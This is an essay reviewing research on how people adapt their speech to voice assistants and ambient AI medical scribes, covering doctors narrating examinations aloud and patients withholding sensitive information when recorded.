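Speech recognition works better for some people than for others, so some must change their speech far more to get the same result. In a 2020 test of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the error rate for African American speakers was about twice that for white speakers. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week video diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed their dialect so that the software would understand them. One said it works "when I talk real clear, and don't use slang words".

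The researchers chose these 30 from 1,865 people who had answered a screening survey, and took only those who already blamed recognition errors on the way they spoke, so the figure of 28 in 30 is not an estimate of how common the habit is among African Americans. The diaries are better evidence of how people feel about it. Twenty participants said having to change their speech bothered them, and 16 found it frustrating. Most blamed the technology for its errors, but five blamed themselves.

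An experiment gives firmer evidence that errors cause some of this harm. Wenzel and colleagues had 108 people use a voice assistant. When it made many errors, Black participants reported lower self-esteem and less positive feelings, but white participants did not (reviewed in *Unheard in the Digital Age*, Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026).

Some people give up on a question instead of changing their accent. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Black older adults asked a Google Home about health. When it didn't understand them, they sometimes tried a different sentence structure or speed, which several compared with switching between ways of speaking elsewhere in their lives. At other times they dropped the question and asked about something else, which is worse for someone looking for medical information than wording the question awkwardly.

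Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić extend the argument to regional and foreign accents and to speech disabilities, because developers train speech recognition mostly on fluent, standard speech. They cite a 2023 study in which the software got up to 49% of words wrong for people with severe stuttering. Assistants also cut people off in the middle of a command, presumably because they treat a pause as the end of a turn. Speaking more clearly does little to help someone who cannot control when a word will come. Many people who stutter already rehearse conversations or avoid speaking, and the review links this constant effort to anxiety and exhaustion. Someone who stutters and has a regional accent faces recognition errors from both.

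Practice can make a device easier to use. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome over a long period, and the person developed stable routines for giving commands. The researchers warn against reading this as an improvement in the person's speech. It is better described as skill in using that device, and a different device might require a different routine.

### Speaking to a scribe that doesn't answer

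An AI scribe usually gives no sign during the visit that it has misheard a word. The habits most likely to carry over are therefore those that come from expectation alone, such as the longer sentences people spoke to an Echo that was not processing their speech. Rewording is less likely to carry over, because Due and Lüchow found that it came after a response from the device.

Doctors can revise their idea of what the software understands as they read its drafts, but patients mostly keep the idea they came with. A patient whom Siri often misunderstands may speak carefully to the doctor's phone for the whole visit and never learn whether this was necessary, while one who trusts the software completely won't learn if it got their words wrong. African American patients and patients with strong accents could therefore end up changing how they talk to their own doctor for software that may not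 need it. None of these studies tested this in a consultation.

Command-like talk is less likely during the visit, when there is usually nothing to ask the scribe to do, than afterwards, when doctors tell the software to fix a detail. A scribe also doesn't interrupt, so people don't have to avoid setting it off. But any remark within range of the microphone can reach the note. The couple who fell silent in front of a research camera show that people can use gestures to keep things from a recorder as well as from a robot.

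The experiments also differ from a consultation because the machine was the only listener. A doctor who slows down and over-pronounces for a scribe does so in front of a patient, who may think the effort is meant for them. Adults make the same vowel adjustments when talking to babies and foreigners, so the patient could easily find it patronizing. This gives doctors a reason to hold back, which suggests they will adjust their voices less for a scribe than people do for a smart speaker.

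Doctors might also pick up the scribe's vocabulary by reading its drafts, although it never speaks. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, collect good evidence that people copy a talking system's words, pitch and pace during a conversation. They say nobody yet knows whether this changes how people speak afterwards. The closest evidence they cite is a study that found speakers in YouTube videos had begun to use words typical of text chatbots.

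Doctors who know what earlier drafts got wrong can prevent some errors, for example by clearly repeating a patient's mumbled answer.

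## How clinicians say their findings aloud for the scribe

Repeating a mumbled answer is one of several habits that doctors have described to researchers. Most of the others occur during the physical examination, when doctors and patients say little but the note needs a lot of detail. Huang and colleagues give the fullest account of these habits, in a study published in November 2026. They interviewed the doctors two years earlier, so some of the faults those doctors were working around may no longer exist. The researchers expect errors in transcription and speaker labelling to matter less as the software improves, but they think the limits of recording only sound will last longer.

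### Seventeen family doctors in Toronto

Twenty-nine people answered the screening survey for the study. Five had never used a scribe, and seven couldn't find a suitable time or stopped answering emails, which left 17 family doctors with an average of 11 years in practice. They used six products between them, and 11 of them ran a scribe in most or all of their visits. Fourteen were satisfied with their scribe, so the findings come mostly from doctors who liked the technology and kept using it.

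Two researchers shadowed five of the doctors for up to four hours each, noting what they said, where they looked and what they typed afterwards. They then interviewed each doctor for half an hour about particular moments, and asked whether something the doctor had said aloud was usual for them. The other 12 doctors each demonstrated their software and talked through an ordinary visit in a 90-minute online session.

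Two researchers sorted the notes and interviews into themes. One applied the final list of codes to everything, and the other independently coded a random half. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then grouped the themes by whom or what the doctor was addressing. The number given for each theme below is how many of the 17 doctors described it.

| Whom or what the doctor addresses | What doctors valued | What caused trouble |
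| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient | Listening and engaging better (10); noticing body language (2) | Introducing the scribe and getting consent (15); patients holding back (7) |
| The patient and the scribe together | Patients understanding more (10); letting the conversation wander (11) | Unspoken information missing from the note (14); stray remarks ending up in it (10) |
| The note | Less to juggle during the visit (12); changing the note by speaking or typing instructions (17) | Checking and correcting errors (17); remembering patients less well (5) |

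These numbers don't measure how many doctors narrate their examinations. A doctor who mentioned missing information may have typed it in, and the researchers did not count how often anyone spoke a finding aloud. The study reports what doctors say they do and why. It excluded the scribes' summaries to protect patients' confidentiality, so it can't show whether the words doctors spoke for the scribe reached the note.

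Some themes concern time and memory more than speech. P17, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. P11 found it harder to recall patients from notes the scribe had written. P11 also missed how typing a note that looked too short, such as one for a patient with a fever and a runny nose, was a reminder of questions still to ask. With a scribe, a doctor may not notice the missing questions until the patient has left.

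### Describing the examination

Several doctors described their examinations more slowly and in more detail than the note required, so that the patient could follow. They also tried to keep clinical terms for the written note. A few of the products made this easier by turning everyday words into clinical ones, so P03 could say "the inner side of your left knee" and the software would write "medial".

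P03, a doctor, thought patients probably appreciate hearing the examination described. Doctors already talk people through a pelvic examination to put them at ease, and a patient learns nothing when a doctor moves their leg around in silence. This is a guess, because the researchers did not interview patients.

Pain causes a particular difficulty for the scribe because patients tend to point to where it is, which is quick and precise but makes no sound. In *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, Barnes and Woods reviewed 177 conversation-analytic studies of primary care. British recordings showed that patients usually look away and stay quiet while a doctor examines them, but when the complaint is pain, they help the doctor find the spot.

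The Toronto doctors dealt with patients' gestures in two ways. P03 put the gesture into words, as in the reply about the left knee. P05 asked the patient to do it, explaining that "the microphone doesn't understand" what "here" means. P03's approach adds one slightly odd sentence to the doctor's speech and lets the patient object if the doctor has named the wrong place. P05's approach makes the patient stop describing the pain and attend to the software, and it works badly for anyone who doesn't know a word for the place.

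Pertinent negatives, the relevant signs and symptoms that a patient does not have, can be awkward to say aloud. One clinician, P01, described telling a patient, in effect, "I don't see this. I don't see that", and explained that this was "not relevant to the patient, but it's relevant to the note". Before they had a scribe, doctors could type these findings without saying them. Hearing them listed may also make the patient think of illnesses they had not considered.

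But hearing a negative finding can also interest the patient. Dina Capalongo, a Pennsylvania doctor, told KFF Health News that she now says her findings aloud for the scribe. When she puts her stethoscope on the artery under a patient's jaw, she might say that she doesn't hear a "bruit", a murmur that can be a sign of narrowed arteries. Patients have told her they never knew why a doctor would listen there. Her remark explains something the patient can feel her doing, which P01's list did not, and this may be why she remembers interest and P01 remembers awkwardness. KFF Health News also reports that saying everything aloud is harder during sensitive examinations.

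### Explaining and summing up

Some doctors also say more about their thinking. P17 began giving the reasons for recommendations aloud and thought this made the care clearer to patients. P12 talks patients with depression or anxiety through everyday advice, such as exercising, getting some sun and staying off social media. The scribe turns what P12 says into a list, which P12 puts in the note and gives to the patient.

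Other doctors finished the visit with an orderly summary, which helped the software organize the note. They believed that patients also benefited from hearing the main points together. Textbooks on consultations recommend summarizing too, but Barnes and Woods report that it can stop patients from saying more. Their source for this is a 1986 Dutch analysis of a single consultation, so the evidence is weak. They also cite British work showing that the form of a doctor's closing summary of the treatment invites the patient to confirm it and discourages further negotiation. A patient who has saved a worry for last could therefore lose the chance to raise it. The Toronto doctors did not mention this, but they would have had trouble noticing worries that patients did not raise.

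### Findings that doctors keep for later

P10 told a patient that she had felt a lump and that it needed further investigation. Later she documented a "large, non-mobile, fixed-to-chest mass" and called it concerning. A lump that doesn't move is more likely to be cancer, and P10 said she would never describe the lump to the patient in those words. Both accounts were accurate, but the one in the note was more alarming.

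Similarly, after a patient had left, P03 typed an instruction to the scribe to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety". Doctors kept such impressions from patients before scribes existed, but they could type them while the patient was talking. A doctor who no longer types during the visit has to remember them until afterwards, along with the corrections.

Some doctors avoid the problem by not using the scribe. P08 usually doesn't mention it in a very sensitive appointment if the patient is new to it, to avoid adding to their stress. P05 had a patient who did not want a delicate matter recorded, even after P05 promised to delete the recording. P05 thought the man wanted only his own doctor to form an opinion of him. The doctors made these decisions on the spot, based on how well they knew the patient and how the patient seemed. They may misjudge patients who say nothing,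 and surveys suggest that some patients censor themselves when doctors keep a record.

Doctors also leave the scribe off when there is little to say. *Physicians’ Lived Experiences with AI Scribes* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2025), an early paper on the same 17 doctors, quotes P12 on visits so predictable that a ready-made template takes no time to complete. The recordings therefore miss some of the most sensitive conversations and some of the most routine. The researchers didn't see these visits either, because they left the room whenever a doctor decided not to use the scribe.

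### How far doctors go

Huang and colleagues describe a spectrum from doctors who kept their usual way of talking, as most did, to those who worked the language of notes into their speech. Doctors who refused to change wanted to protect their relationship with the patient, but the scribe's drafts were clinically imprecise and needed more correcting. Doctors moved along the spectrum as the demands of a visit changed. A doctor might chat freely about a patient's family and then switch to careful description for a heart examination.

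All 17 doctors also described instructing the scribe after the visit, and some had to do this when the consultation was in a language their product didn't support. A doctor who can say "left knee, no swelling" after the visit has less reason to say it during the conversation, where it may confuse the patient, provided they still remember it afterwards.

The researchers think that reducing the mental effort of these choices could make scribes more effective and acceptable. One of their suggestions is that a scribe might alert the doctor to a serious omission before the patient leaves. The doctor could then narrate less and only supply what was missing, but the alert would add an interruption to the visit.

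### Other clinics and hospitals

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports the same habits from interviews with other clinicians. Eighteen participants described changing how they communicate so that they have less to edit later. Ten of them state the side and location when a patient gestures, as in "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm". One announces a rectal examination and then an anoscopy, in which the doctor looks into the anal canal through a short tube. Others say the standard phrases of an examination report aloud. Because the interviews were about editing, they probably brought out more of these tactics than general interviews about scribes would have.

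*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) reports on a pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. Researchers interviewed 45 people, just under half of them clinicians, and watched 16 hours of consultations. At three of the four sites, they watched clinics both before the pilot and about a month into it. Clinicians said they had become more structured and explicit because the drafts contained errors, and some worried that they sounded "like a parrot". One GP tried to be very clear about each step, "as if there was a ghost in the room", which made them feel more robotic. A researcher in a hospital clinic also noted a clinician speaking "somewhat mechanically at times" to the patient and the scribe. Nearly everything else known about narrating comes from clinicians' own reports.

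Some of the English clinicians felt that reasoning aloud reinforced good practice, while others found that it disrupted the way they naturally talked to patients. Perkins, an American doctor, is firmly in the first group. In Dartmouth Health's *Will an AI Scribe Improve Your Doctor Visit?*, she reports sharing more of her thinking and narrating the heart examination, including when she hears no murmurs. Dartmouth Health is a hospital system explaining its own tool to patients, so it had little reason to choose a doctor who disliked the tool.

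Saying findings aloud doesn't always get them into the note. In *The Listening Machine*, Nathan Baggett, an emergency doctor in Minnesota, describes his first attempts. He awkwardly told a patient that their lungs were "nice and clear" and that their "work of breathing" was normal. The scribe's draft left out most of the examination findings he had spoken. It also attributed some remarks to the wrong people, because relatives, a nurse and an ambulance crew had talked over each other. He put the phone away for the rest of the shift but tried again later. He now lets the scribe write the patient's history, and writes the examination and his reasoning himself for all but the simplest visits.

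If doctors learn from their drafts, as the reinterpretation of the Hawthorne studies suggests, they can also learn to stop narrating, as Baggett's case shows. A doctor who says six findings aloud and sees only two in the draft has put up with the social awkwardness of narrating and still has to type the other four. Narrating may therefore spread in quiet rooms with a good product but fade in noisy rooms.

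Staff in intensive care expect something different, because their listeners are mostly colleagues. Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, interviewed 52 doctors, nurses and other staff at two Californian hospitals. Their units did not yet have a scribe, and the interviewer demonstrated one first. A senior doctor predicted fewer offhand remarks and more exact terms, with "prerenal acute kidney injury" replacing the abbreviation "AKI". Prerenal means that the cause is poor blood flow to the kidneys. Colleagues would understand such terms, so doctors could speak for the note without confusing anyone. But a respiratory therapist thought that people might describe cases less frankly. The staff had only seen a demonstration, and the Toronto doctors' experience suggests that many of them would carry on as before.

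### Online commentary, an older habit

Doctors described their examinations aloud long before ambient scribes. Heritage and Stivers (1999), in *Online commentary in acute medical visits*, named this talk about what the doctor is seeing, feeling or hearing "online commentary", where "online" means "as it happens". They argued that it prepares patients for the news that nothing much is wrong, which can imply that they had no good reason to come and which they may resist.

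Heritage (2016), in *Online Commentary in Primary Care and Emergency Room Settings*, describes a visit in which a mother brought in her 11-year-old daughter with what she called an ear infection, which suggested that she was hoping for antibiotics. The paediatrician said of the left ear, "This one looks perfect", and then that the right one looked even more perfect. The throat was a "little bit red", but he saw nothing that looked infected. The mother answered "Really" and asked about allergies. He then found slight swelling in the lymph nodes on the left, which explained the girl's pain and justified the visit. By the time he suggested lozenges rather than antibiotics, he had already presented his evidence piece by piece. The mother, who could not look into the ears herself, accepted his advice.

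The figures fit this account but don't prove it. For *Online commentary during the physical examination* (2003), Mangione-Smith, Stivers and colleagues taped visits to ten paediatricians by children with coughs, sore throats and earaches. In 26 of the visits, the doctor diagnosed a virus, commented on the examination and believed that the parent expected antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 4 of the 15 visits where all their comments were reassuring, and in 10 of the 11 where at least one comment suggested a problem. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The influence could also run the other way, since a doctor who has already decided to prescribe may describe a throat as worse than it is. Reassuring comments did not make visits significantly longer.

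All ten paediatricians commented on their examinations, in 60 to 100% of their visits. *Reducing inappropriate antibiotics prescribing* covered 38 Californian paediatricians and found commentary in 73% of visits with a viral diagnosis. Many doctors who say a scribe taught them to narrate were therefore probably doing some of it already. Without recordings from before the scribe arrived, nobody can tell how much narration it added.

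Doctors mention different findings when speaking for a patient than when speaking for a record. Heritage notes that doctors mainly comment to patients on absent or mild signs, and that these comments support the reassurance they give later. A note should include every finding that bears on the diagnosis, including worrying ones and negatives that would mean nothing to the patient. Textbook writers already disagreed about the risks of commentary. One warned that patients may take silence as a sign of something terrible. Another advised doctors never to say "That's normal", because patients will assume the worst when the doctor examines the next part without saying it. A scribe makes this second problem harder to avoid. If a doctor narrates steadily and then stops at a bad finding, the patient notices the pause and the note lacks the finding. P10 dealt with this by giving a mild version aloud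 and a full one in writing.

The wording differs too. A mother watching the doctor look into her daughter's left ear understands "This one looks perfect". Software that only has the audio would have to work out which ear it was from the next remark, about the right ear. A capable language model could probably do that, but "perfect" still doesn't describe the eardrum for another doctor. Heritage also points out that "I don't see any fluid" is a weaker claim than "There isn't any fluid", because it allows for fluid that the doctor can't see. Shortening the remark to "no fluid" in the draft makes the doctor sound more certain.

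When doctors comment on an examination for the patient's benefit, they don't usually expect a reply. They rarely look at the patient, and patients rarely answer. This may make narrating for a scribe easier to fit in, since patients are used to remarks that don't seem to be for anyone in particular. But patients are likely to hear the remarks as news about themselves, even if the doctor is making them for the note. A doctor who lists normal findings for the scribe is also preparing the patient to hear that nothing is wrong. That may be welcome, but it is a problem if the doctor hasn't reached the worrying part yet.

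Hospital trauma teams also call out their findings. Heritage quotes a transcript from an American emergency room, where a man had arrived after driving into a pole. One doctor said "Airway intact. Lungs equal." Another added "No chest flail", meaning that no broken section of ribs was moving separately from the rest. The nurse keeping the record answered "Thanks". The calls also helped colleagues see what to do next and let the senior doctor follow the examination while looking at a monitor. Team members used the clipped phrases of a written note because everyone listening understood them. The nurse's "Thanks" confirmed that the findings were on the record, and an ambient scribe usually gives no such confirmation.

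A student doctor in *Patients embodied and as-a-body within bedside teaching encounters* examined a woman's goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, while her teacher watched. She first reported to the teacher, calling the goitre "it" and the patient "she". Then she noticed an uneasy smile and turned to the patient to explain and reassure. She could change her wording because she was speaking to one person at a time. A doctor with a scribe has to find words that suit both the patient and the scribe, or say the finding twice.

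### One examination, three ways

Suppose a doctor examines the man with the sore left knee by pressing on the joint, bending it and pushing it from the side. The knee is tender on the inner side, isn't swollen and bends fully, and the ligaments hold firm. The doctor also thinks the man is more frightened than a sore knee would explain. This examination and its drafts are made up, but they contain the kinds of gaps and errors that doctors and reviewers have described.

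A doctor who examines a man's painful left knee without describing the findings aloud might say only "Let's have a look", "Does that hurt?" and "Huh, OK". The man answers "Yes, there" once and "No" twice. The draft note reads "Left knee pain, tender on examination". The software can't tell whether the doctor found no swelling or didn't look for any. If it adds a familiar phrase such as "no swelling", that would be correct only by luck.

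A doctor who narrates says, "I'm pressing on the inner side of your left knee, and that's the sore spot. No swelling. It bends all the way. Now I'm pushing from the side, and it feels firm." The draft places the tenderness correctly and records the full bend. But the speech recognition has transcribed "no swelling" as "now swelling", and the language model has misinterpreted "firm" as describing how the knee feels to the touch. The third doctor says the same words and gets the same draft, but corrects both errors and adds a line about the patient's anxiety.

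| What the doctor found | Silent | Narrated | Narrated, then corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tender on the inner side | "Tender", no location | Correct | Correct |
| No swelling | Missing | "Swelling present" | Correct |
| Bends fully | Missing | Correct | Correct |
| Ligaments hold firm | Missing | "Firm to touch" | Correct |
| Unusually anxious | Missing | Missing | Added |

Narrating without checking produced a fuller note than silence, but the note included a false finding that could send the man for a scan he doesn't need. The silent doctor could have reached the same final note by typing in everything that was missing, which is close to what most of the Toronto doctors did. That takes more typing, and the doctor has to remember four findings with almost no reminder of them in the draft.

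After the silent examination, the man knows only that the doctor said "huh", but after either of the narrated ones he knows that his knee isn't swollen and bends normally, so he may be readier to hear that he just needs to rest it. The doctor could also have prevented one of the errors by saying "the ligaments feel firm" instead of "it feels firm", and the man would have understood just as well.

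## What patients and clinicians leave unsaid

Withholding is harder to count than narrating because it adds no words to a recording. Patients who withhold something often still give a partial answer. *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?*, a commentary from the university UTHealth Houston, describes an invented patient who lost a job and three months ago stopped taking a medicine they couldn't afford, but who tells the doctor only "I've missed a few doses." Even if the scribe captured that sentence perfectly, the doctor would still think the patient forgets pills. Most of the evidence on withholding comes from asking people what they would do at a hypothetical visit.

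### The New York University study

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) examines how clinicians at a large New York hospital system ask patients to agree to an AI scribe, and what patients think of it. Between March and December 2024, the researchers emailed 34 clinicians who had taken part in an early pilot, and 18 agreed to let someone watch them at work. Thirteen of the 18 worked in internal medicine or primary care. Observers noted how the clinicians introduced the scribe and asked for permission, then interviewed them straight afterwards.

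To protect privacy, the researchers did not question the patients in those rooms. They recruited 103 patients separately through Dscout, a company whose app pays people to take part in research. Members qualified if they were patients of the same hospital system and said they had been to a visit with a scribe. They earned $30 for a 60-minute survey that asked about those visits and about hypothetical scenarios. Their average age was 37, four in five had at least a college degree, and 92% spoke English as their first language. People who answer surveys through an app may also worry less than most about giving information to companies.

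About three-quarters of the patients (77) were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, and 65 said it would not change their behaviour at a routine physical examination. But 36 (35%) said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 (41%) about sexual health and 53 (51%) about illicit activity.

The researchers also tested two ways of asking for consent. After a brief explanation, 84 patients (82%) agreed to the scribe. After a longer one that described the AI features, the data storage and the role of the company, 57 (55%) did. The longer version added all these details at once, so the result doesn't show which of them put people off. The company's role is a likely reason, since 61 patients said they did not want their data shared with the company.

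### Predictions and behaviour

In the survey, 18% of patients declined even the brief request, but they were answering in an app, with no doctor waiting to start recording. Patients in real clinics rarely refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients declined when clinics notified them in a standard way.

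People may find a scribe less troubling in the room than in a questionnaire, and they may also find it hard to refuse. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York physicians asked. A patient who agrees can still withhold information. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses a hypothetical patient who wonders whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient refuses the scribe on the consent form to avoid leaving audio evidence of drug use. At the visit, an assistant remarks that most patients agree, and the doctor explains that the scribe now does the documentation. The patient gives in, which a clinic would count as successful consent, but answers "No" when the doctor asks about any other concerns.

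The censorship figures are also predictions. Lawrence and colleagues don't report how many of the 103 had held something back at a recorded visit, or how many would hide the same things from a doctor who types. Some people tell no doctor about their drug use. The 35 to 51% therefore show which subjects make people wary, but they don't estimate how many disclosures a scribe prevents.

British surveys suggest the same. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll of 4,039 adults, in which 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check. The share fell to 29% for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, asked about comfort, and uncomfortable patients may still speak. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence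 in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) asked more directly about openness. Of 54 people in the waiting room of a fracture clinic near London, 16 agreed that they would be less open about their concerns and 24 disagreed. Sixteen is surprisingly high for a fracture clinic, where few patients have anything embarrassing to discuss.

Patients may wrongly predict how recording will affect what they say. A patient who expects to be guarded may forget the phone on the desk once they start describing a frightening night, as Labov's storytellers forgot to watch their pronunciation. Another who ticked "no change" may hesitate when the doctor asks how much they drink.

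### Why people hold back

Some patients fear leaks, and one of the New York patients would want a written agreement that nobody would leak or share the information. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports a survey at the Californian health system UC Davis before it introduced a scribe. Respondents wrote 1,330 comments raising concerns. About 15% were about privacy and security, 13% expressed dislike of being recorded at all, and the largest group, 39%, was about the accuracy of the notes. Gerke and Simon think patients could also say less if they doubt that the doctor will catch the scribe's mistakes.

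People worry about permanent records even when they trust the security. Another New York patient did not expect a leak, but disliked that the information would "permanently be on record somewhere". Doctors have long kept notes, but they wrote down only a small part of what patients told them, and the rest was soon forgotten. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found similar fears in online posts, including one that warned health systems would transcribe every conversation "for a wide range of uses".

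Some patients have a more specific fear of legal exposure. In the New York survey, 80 of the 103 patients wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity at a recorded visit carried legal risks. One, citing the political climate around women's health, was "terrified" that someone could gather the information and use it against them. American privacy law protects patients only partly. Gerke and Simon explain that the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors and usually the companies that supply their scribes. It stops applying once a hospital has removed names and other identifiers from the data, although others can sometimes still work out who the patients are. They also cite a chiropractor who was convicted under the federal wiretapping law after he recorded patients for supposedly medical purposes and used the recordings to teach colleagues how to sell long courses of treatment.

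Patients can face stigma without a leak or a lawsuit. Someone may dread a relative learning that they saw a psychiatrist at all, or a new doctor reading about an old addiction before meeting them. The signed note alone can reveal either fact, so deleting the audio would not help.

Finally, some people object to a third party forming a view of them. The Toronto-area doctor P05 suspected that one patient felt this way. Similarly, 65 of the New York patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 31 were comfortable with AI helping to make a diagnosis.

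Who a person thinks is listening can change what they disclose. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) covers people with disabilities who use AI assistants such as chatbots. Six of them found it freer or easier to tell an assistant about their disabilities than to tell a person, because they thought of it as a discreet helper. Three told it less than they would tell someone they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Both groups were applying recipient design to what they disclosed as well as how they phrased it. A patient whose appointment is recorded by an AI scribe is in a different position, because they may trust their doctor but can't choose to tell only the doctor.

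### Doctors who watch their words

Clinicians in the New York study shared many of these worries. Many did not know how the company stored or secured the recordings. One became uneasy on hearing that the data would be kept for up to a year so the product team could study the transcripts. Another called it "a bit creepy" that the scribe captures everything said in the room. A third expected to be more careful while recording, citing the Hawthorne effect.

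They also feared lawsuits, and wondered whether a patient's lawyer could obtain the recording. One physician worried that if the AI lists every complaint mentioned in passing "and you didn't address one, then you may be held liable". For example, a patient who came about a rash might mention on the way out that their chest has felt tight. A busy doctor who writes their own note might forget the remark or leave it out. With an AI scribe, the remark is likely to appear in the draft, and the doctor has to follow it up, leave it in the note unanswered, or delete something the patient said.

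This could be good for patients, because doctors would have a reason to deal with the tight chest. But doctors would also have a reason to avoid open questions near the end of a visit, since they would have to address each new complaint. Lawrence and colleagues report the worry but not what doctors did about it. Some of the clinicians they studied felt more accountable knowing that the scribe recorded every interaction, which suggests that fear and conscientiousness may be hard to tell apart.

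### Actors in Dubai and a clinic for immigrants

Two accounts give more detail on what withholding might look like, but both are weak evidence. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai saw trained actors at a simulation centre, first taking notes in the usual way and then using an AI scribe. Four of the actors, who had played patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression, then discussed the consultations in a group.

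The actor who played the patient with schizophrenia thought they would "maybe" refuse a scribe in that role. Another said her depressed character worried about what her in-laws would say if they knew she had seen a psychiatrist. These are informed guesses, since the actors had nothing of their own to hide. Only two of the eight psychiatrists remembered asking permission to record, perhaps only because everyone knew the patients were actors.

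The same actors also noticed more eye contact when the psychiatrist wasn't typing, which could make patients more open. One said that after ten minutes the consultation was like talking to a friend. Some psychiatrists felt they had more time to ask about past trauma. But the scribe consultations always came second, when the psychiatrists had already practised, so practice may explain some of the difference.

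The other account is by a doctor who writes online as drgigimagan (2026) and works at an American safety-net clinic, which treats people with little money or insurance. The doctor uses a scribe in about 80% of visits and sees many patients in Spanish, some of them without legal immigration status. One patient who normally talked freely paused at a question about her living situation, glanced at the computer, gave a shorter answer and moved on. The doctor has seen this repeatedly, and a colleague who also speaks patients' language uses the scribe less because of it.

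When a conversation is likely to touch on immigration, housing or violence by a partner, the doctor now pauses the scribe and tells the patient in Spanish that this is so they can talk in private. Patients visibly relax. This is the closest thing to evidence that people withhold information in real visits, but it comes from one observer who already suspected the scribe. The doctor doesn't report asking the patient why she hesitated, and a promise of privacy might also relax a patient who had never thought about the scribe.

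### Patients who don't know

Even so, many patients seem untroubled. In the Dutch interviews in *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), most patients had not noticed the microphone, and most said, when asked, that the scribe did not inhibit them. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, one of the largest surveys of people whose visits used a scribe, found that most thought it helpful and wanted it used again. Most respondents were 70 or older, though, and the survey didn't ask about privacy or trust.

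People who don't know that a scribe is recording them can't adapt to it, so their openness isn't evidence that patients who do know would speak as freely. Some of the Dutch GPs usually didn't explain the tool, because explaining takes time. In the Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had been to an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe. Many of their doctors probably weren't using one, but others may not have mentioned it. According to the Oman Observer article *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, American doctors who are short of time may ask only whether the patient minds a tool that helps with notes, without mentioning that it records audio.

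Some patients learn only after a visit that it was recorded. One told Healthwatch that they "certainly would not have shared" some of what they told their GP had they known. This account describes a real visit, but it comes from one of 44 people who chose to send in their stories. In California, a patient who is suing the health system Sharp HealthCare learned of the recording by reading his notes, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). If the allegation is true, those patients spoke freely only because nobody had told them about the recording. They may well be more careful at their next visit, whether or not it is recorded.

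### Searching the notes for what is missing

No experiment seems to have tested whether patients disclose less when a scribe is running. The closest study of medical records is *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two health systems in eastern Massachusetts, in four groups of about 5,000. One group was written with AI scribes, one with human scribes, and one by doctors without scribes in the same period. Doctors without scribes also wrote the fourth group, a year earlier. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, race and history of depression, and had a language model, GPT-4o, rate the psychiatric symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas.

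Notes from AI scribes had the highest ratings in all six areas. In the area that covers fear and low mood, for example, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.79 for human scribes and 1.57 for doctors working alone at the time. One might have expected lower ratings for AI scribes if patients had held back a great deal. But an AI scribe writes down more of what patients say, and its notes were about 70% longer than those of doctors working alone, so patients could have said less while more of it reached the note.

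Doctors nevertheless did less about depression in visits with an AI scribe. They diagnosed it, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient to a mental health service in 14% of these visits, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe, 17% of visits without a scribe in the same period, and 16% of visits in the year before. After adjustment for other differences, the odds were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe in the same period. The gap came mainly from diagnosis codes, since prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly. Castro and colleagues suggest that automated notes might make doctors less active, as autopilots can make pilots.

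Withholding could also explain it, if patients mentioned poor sleep but kept their worst symptoms to themselves. Doctors' habit of leaving the scribe off in sensitive visits could explain it too, because it would move patients with depression into the other groups. The notes don't show whether either explanation is right. Few of the patients had much about depression to hide. On a standard depression questionnaire, only 5% scored 10 or more, a common threshold for further assessment, and scores were almost the same in all four groups.

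In the Californian trial that Henry and colleagues analysed, taping a visit made no significant difference to whether patients reported discussing symptoms such as low mood. This is mildly reassuring, but patients have less to fear from a tape that stays with researchers than from software that adds to their medical record.

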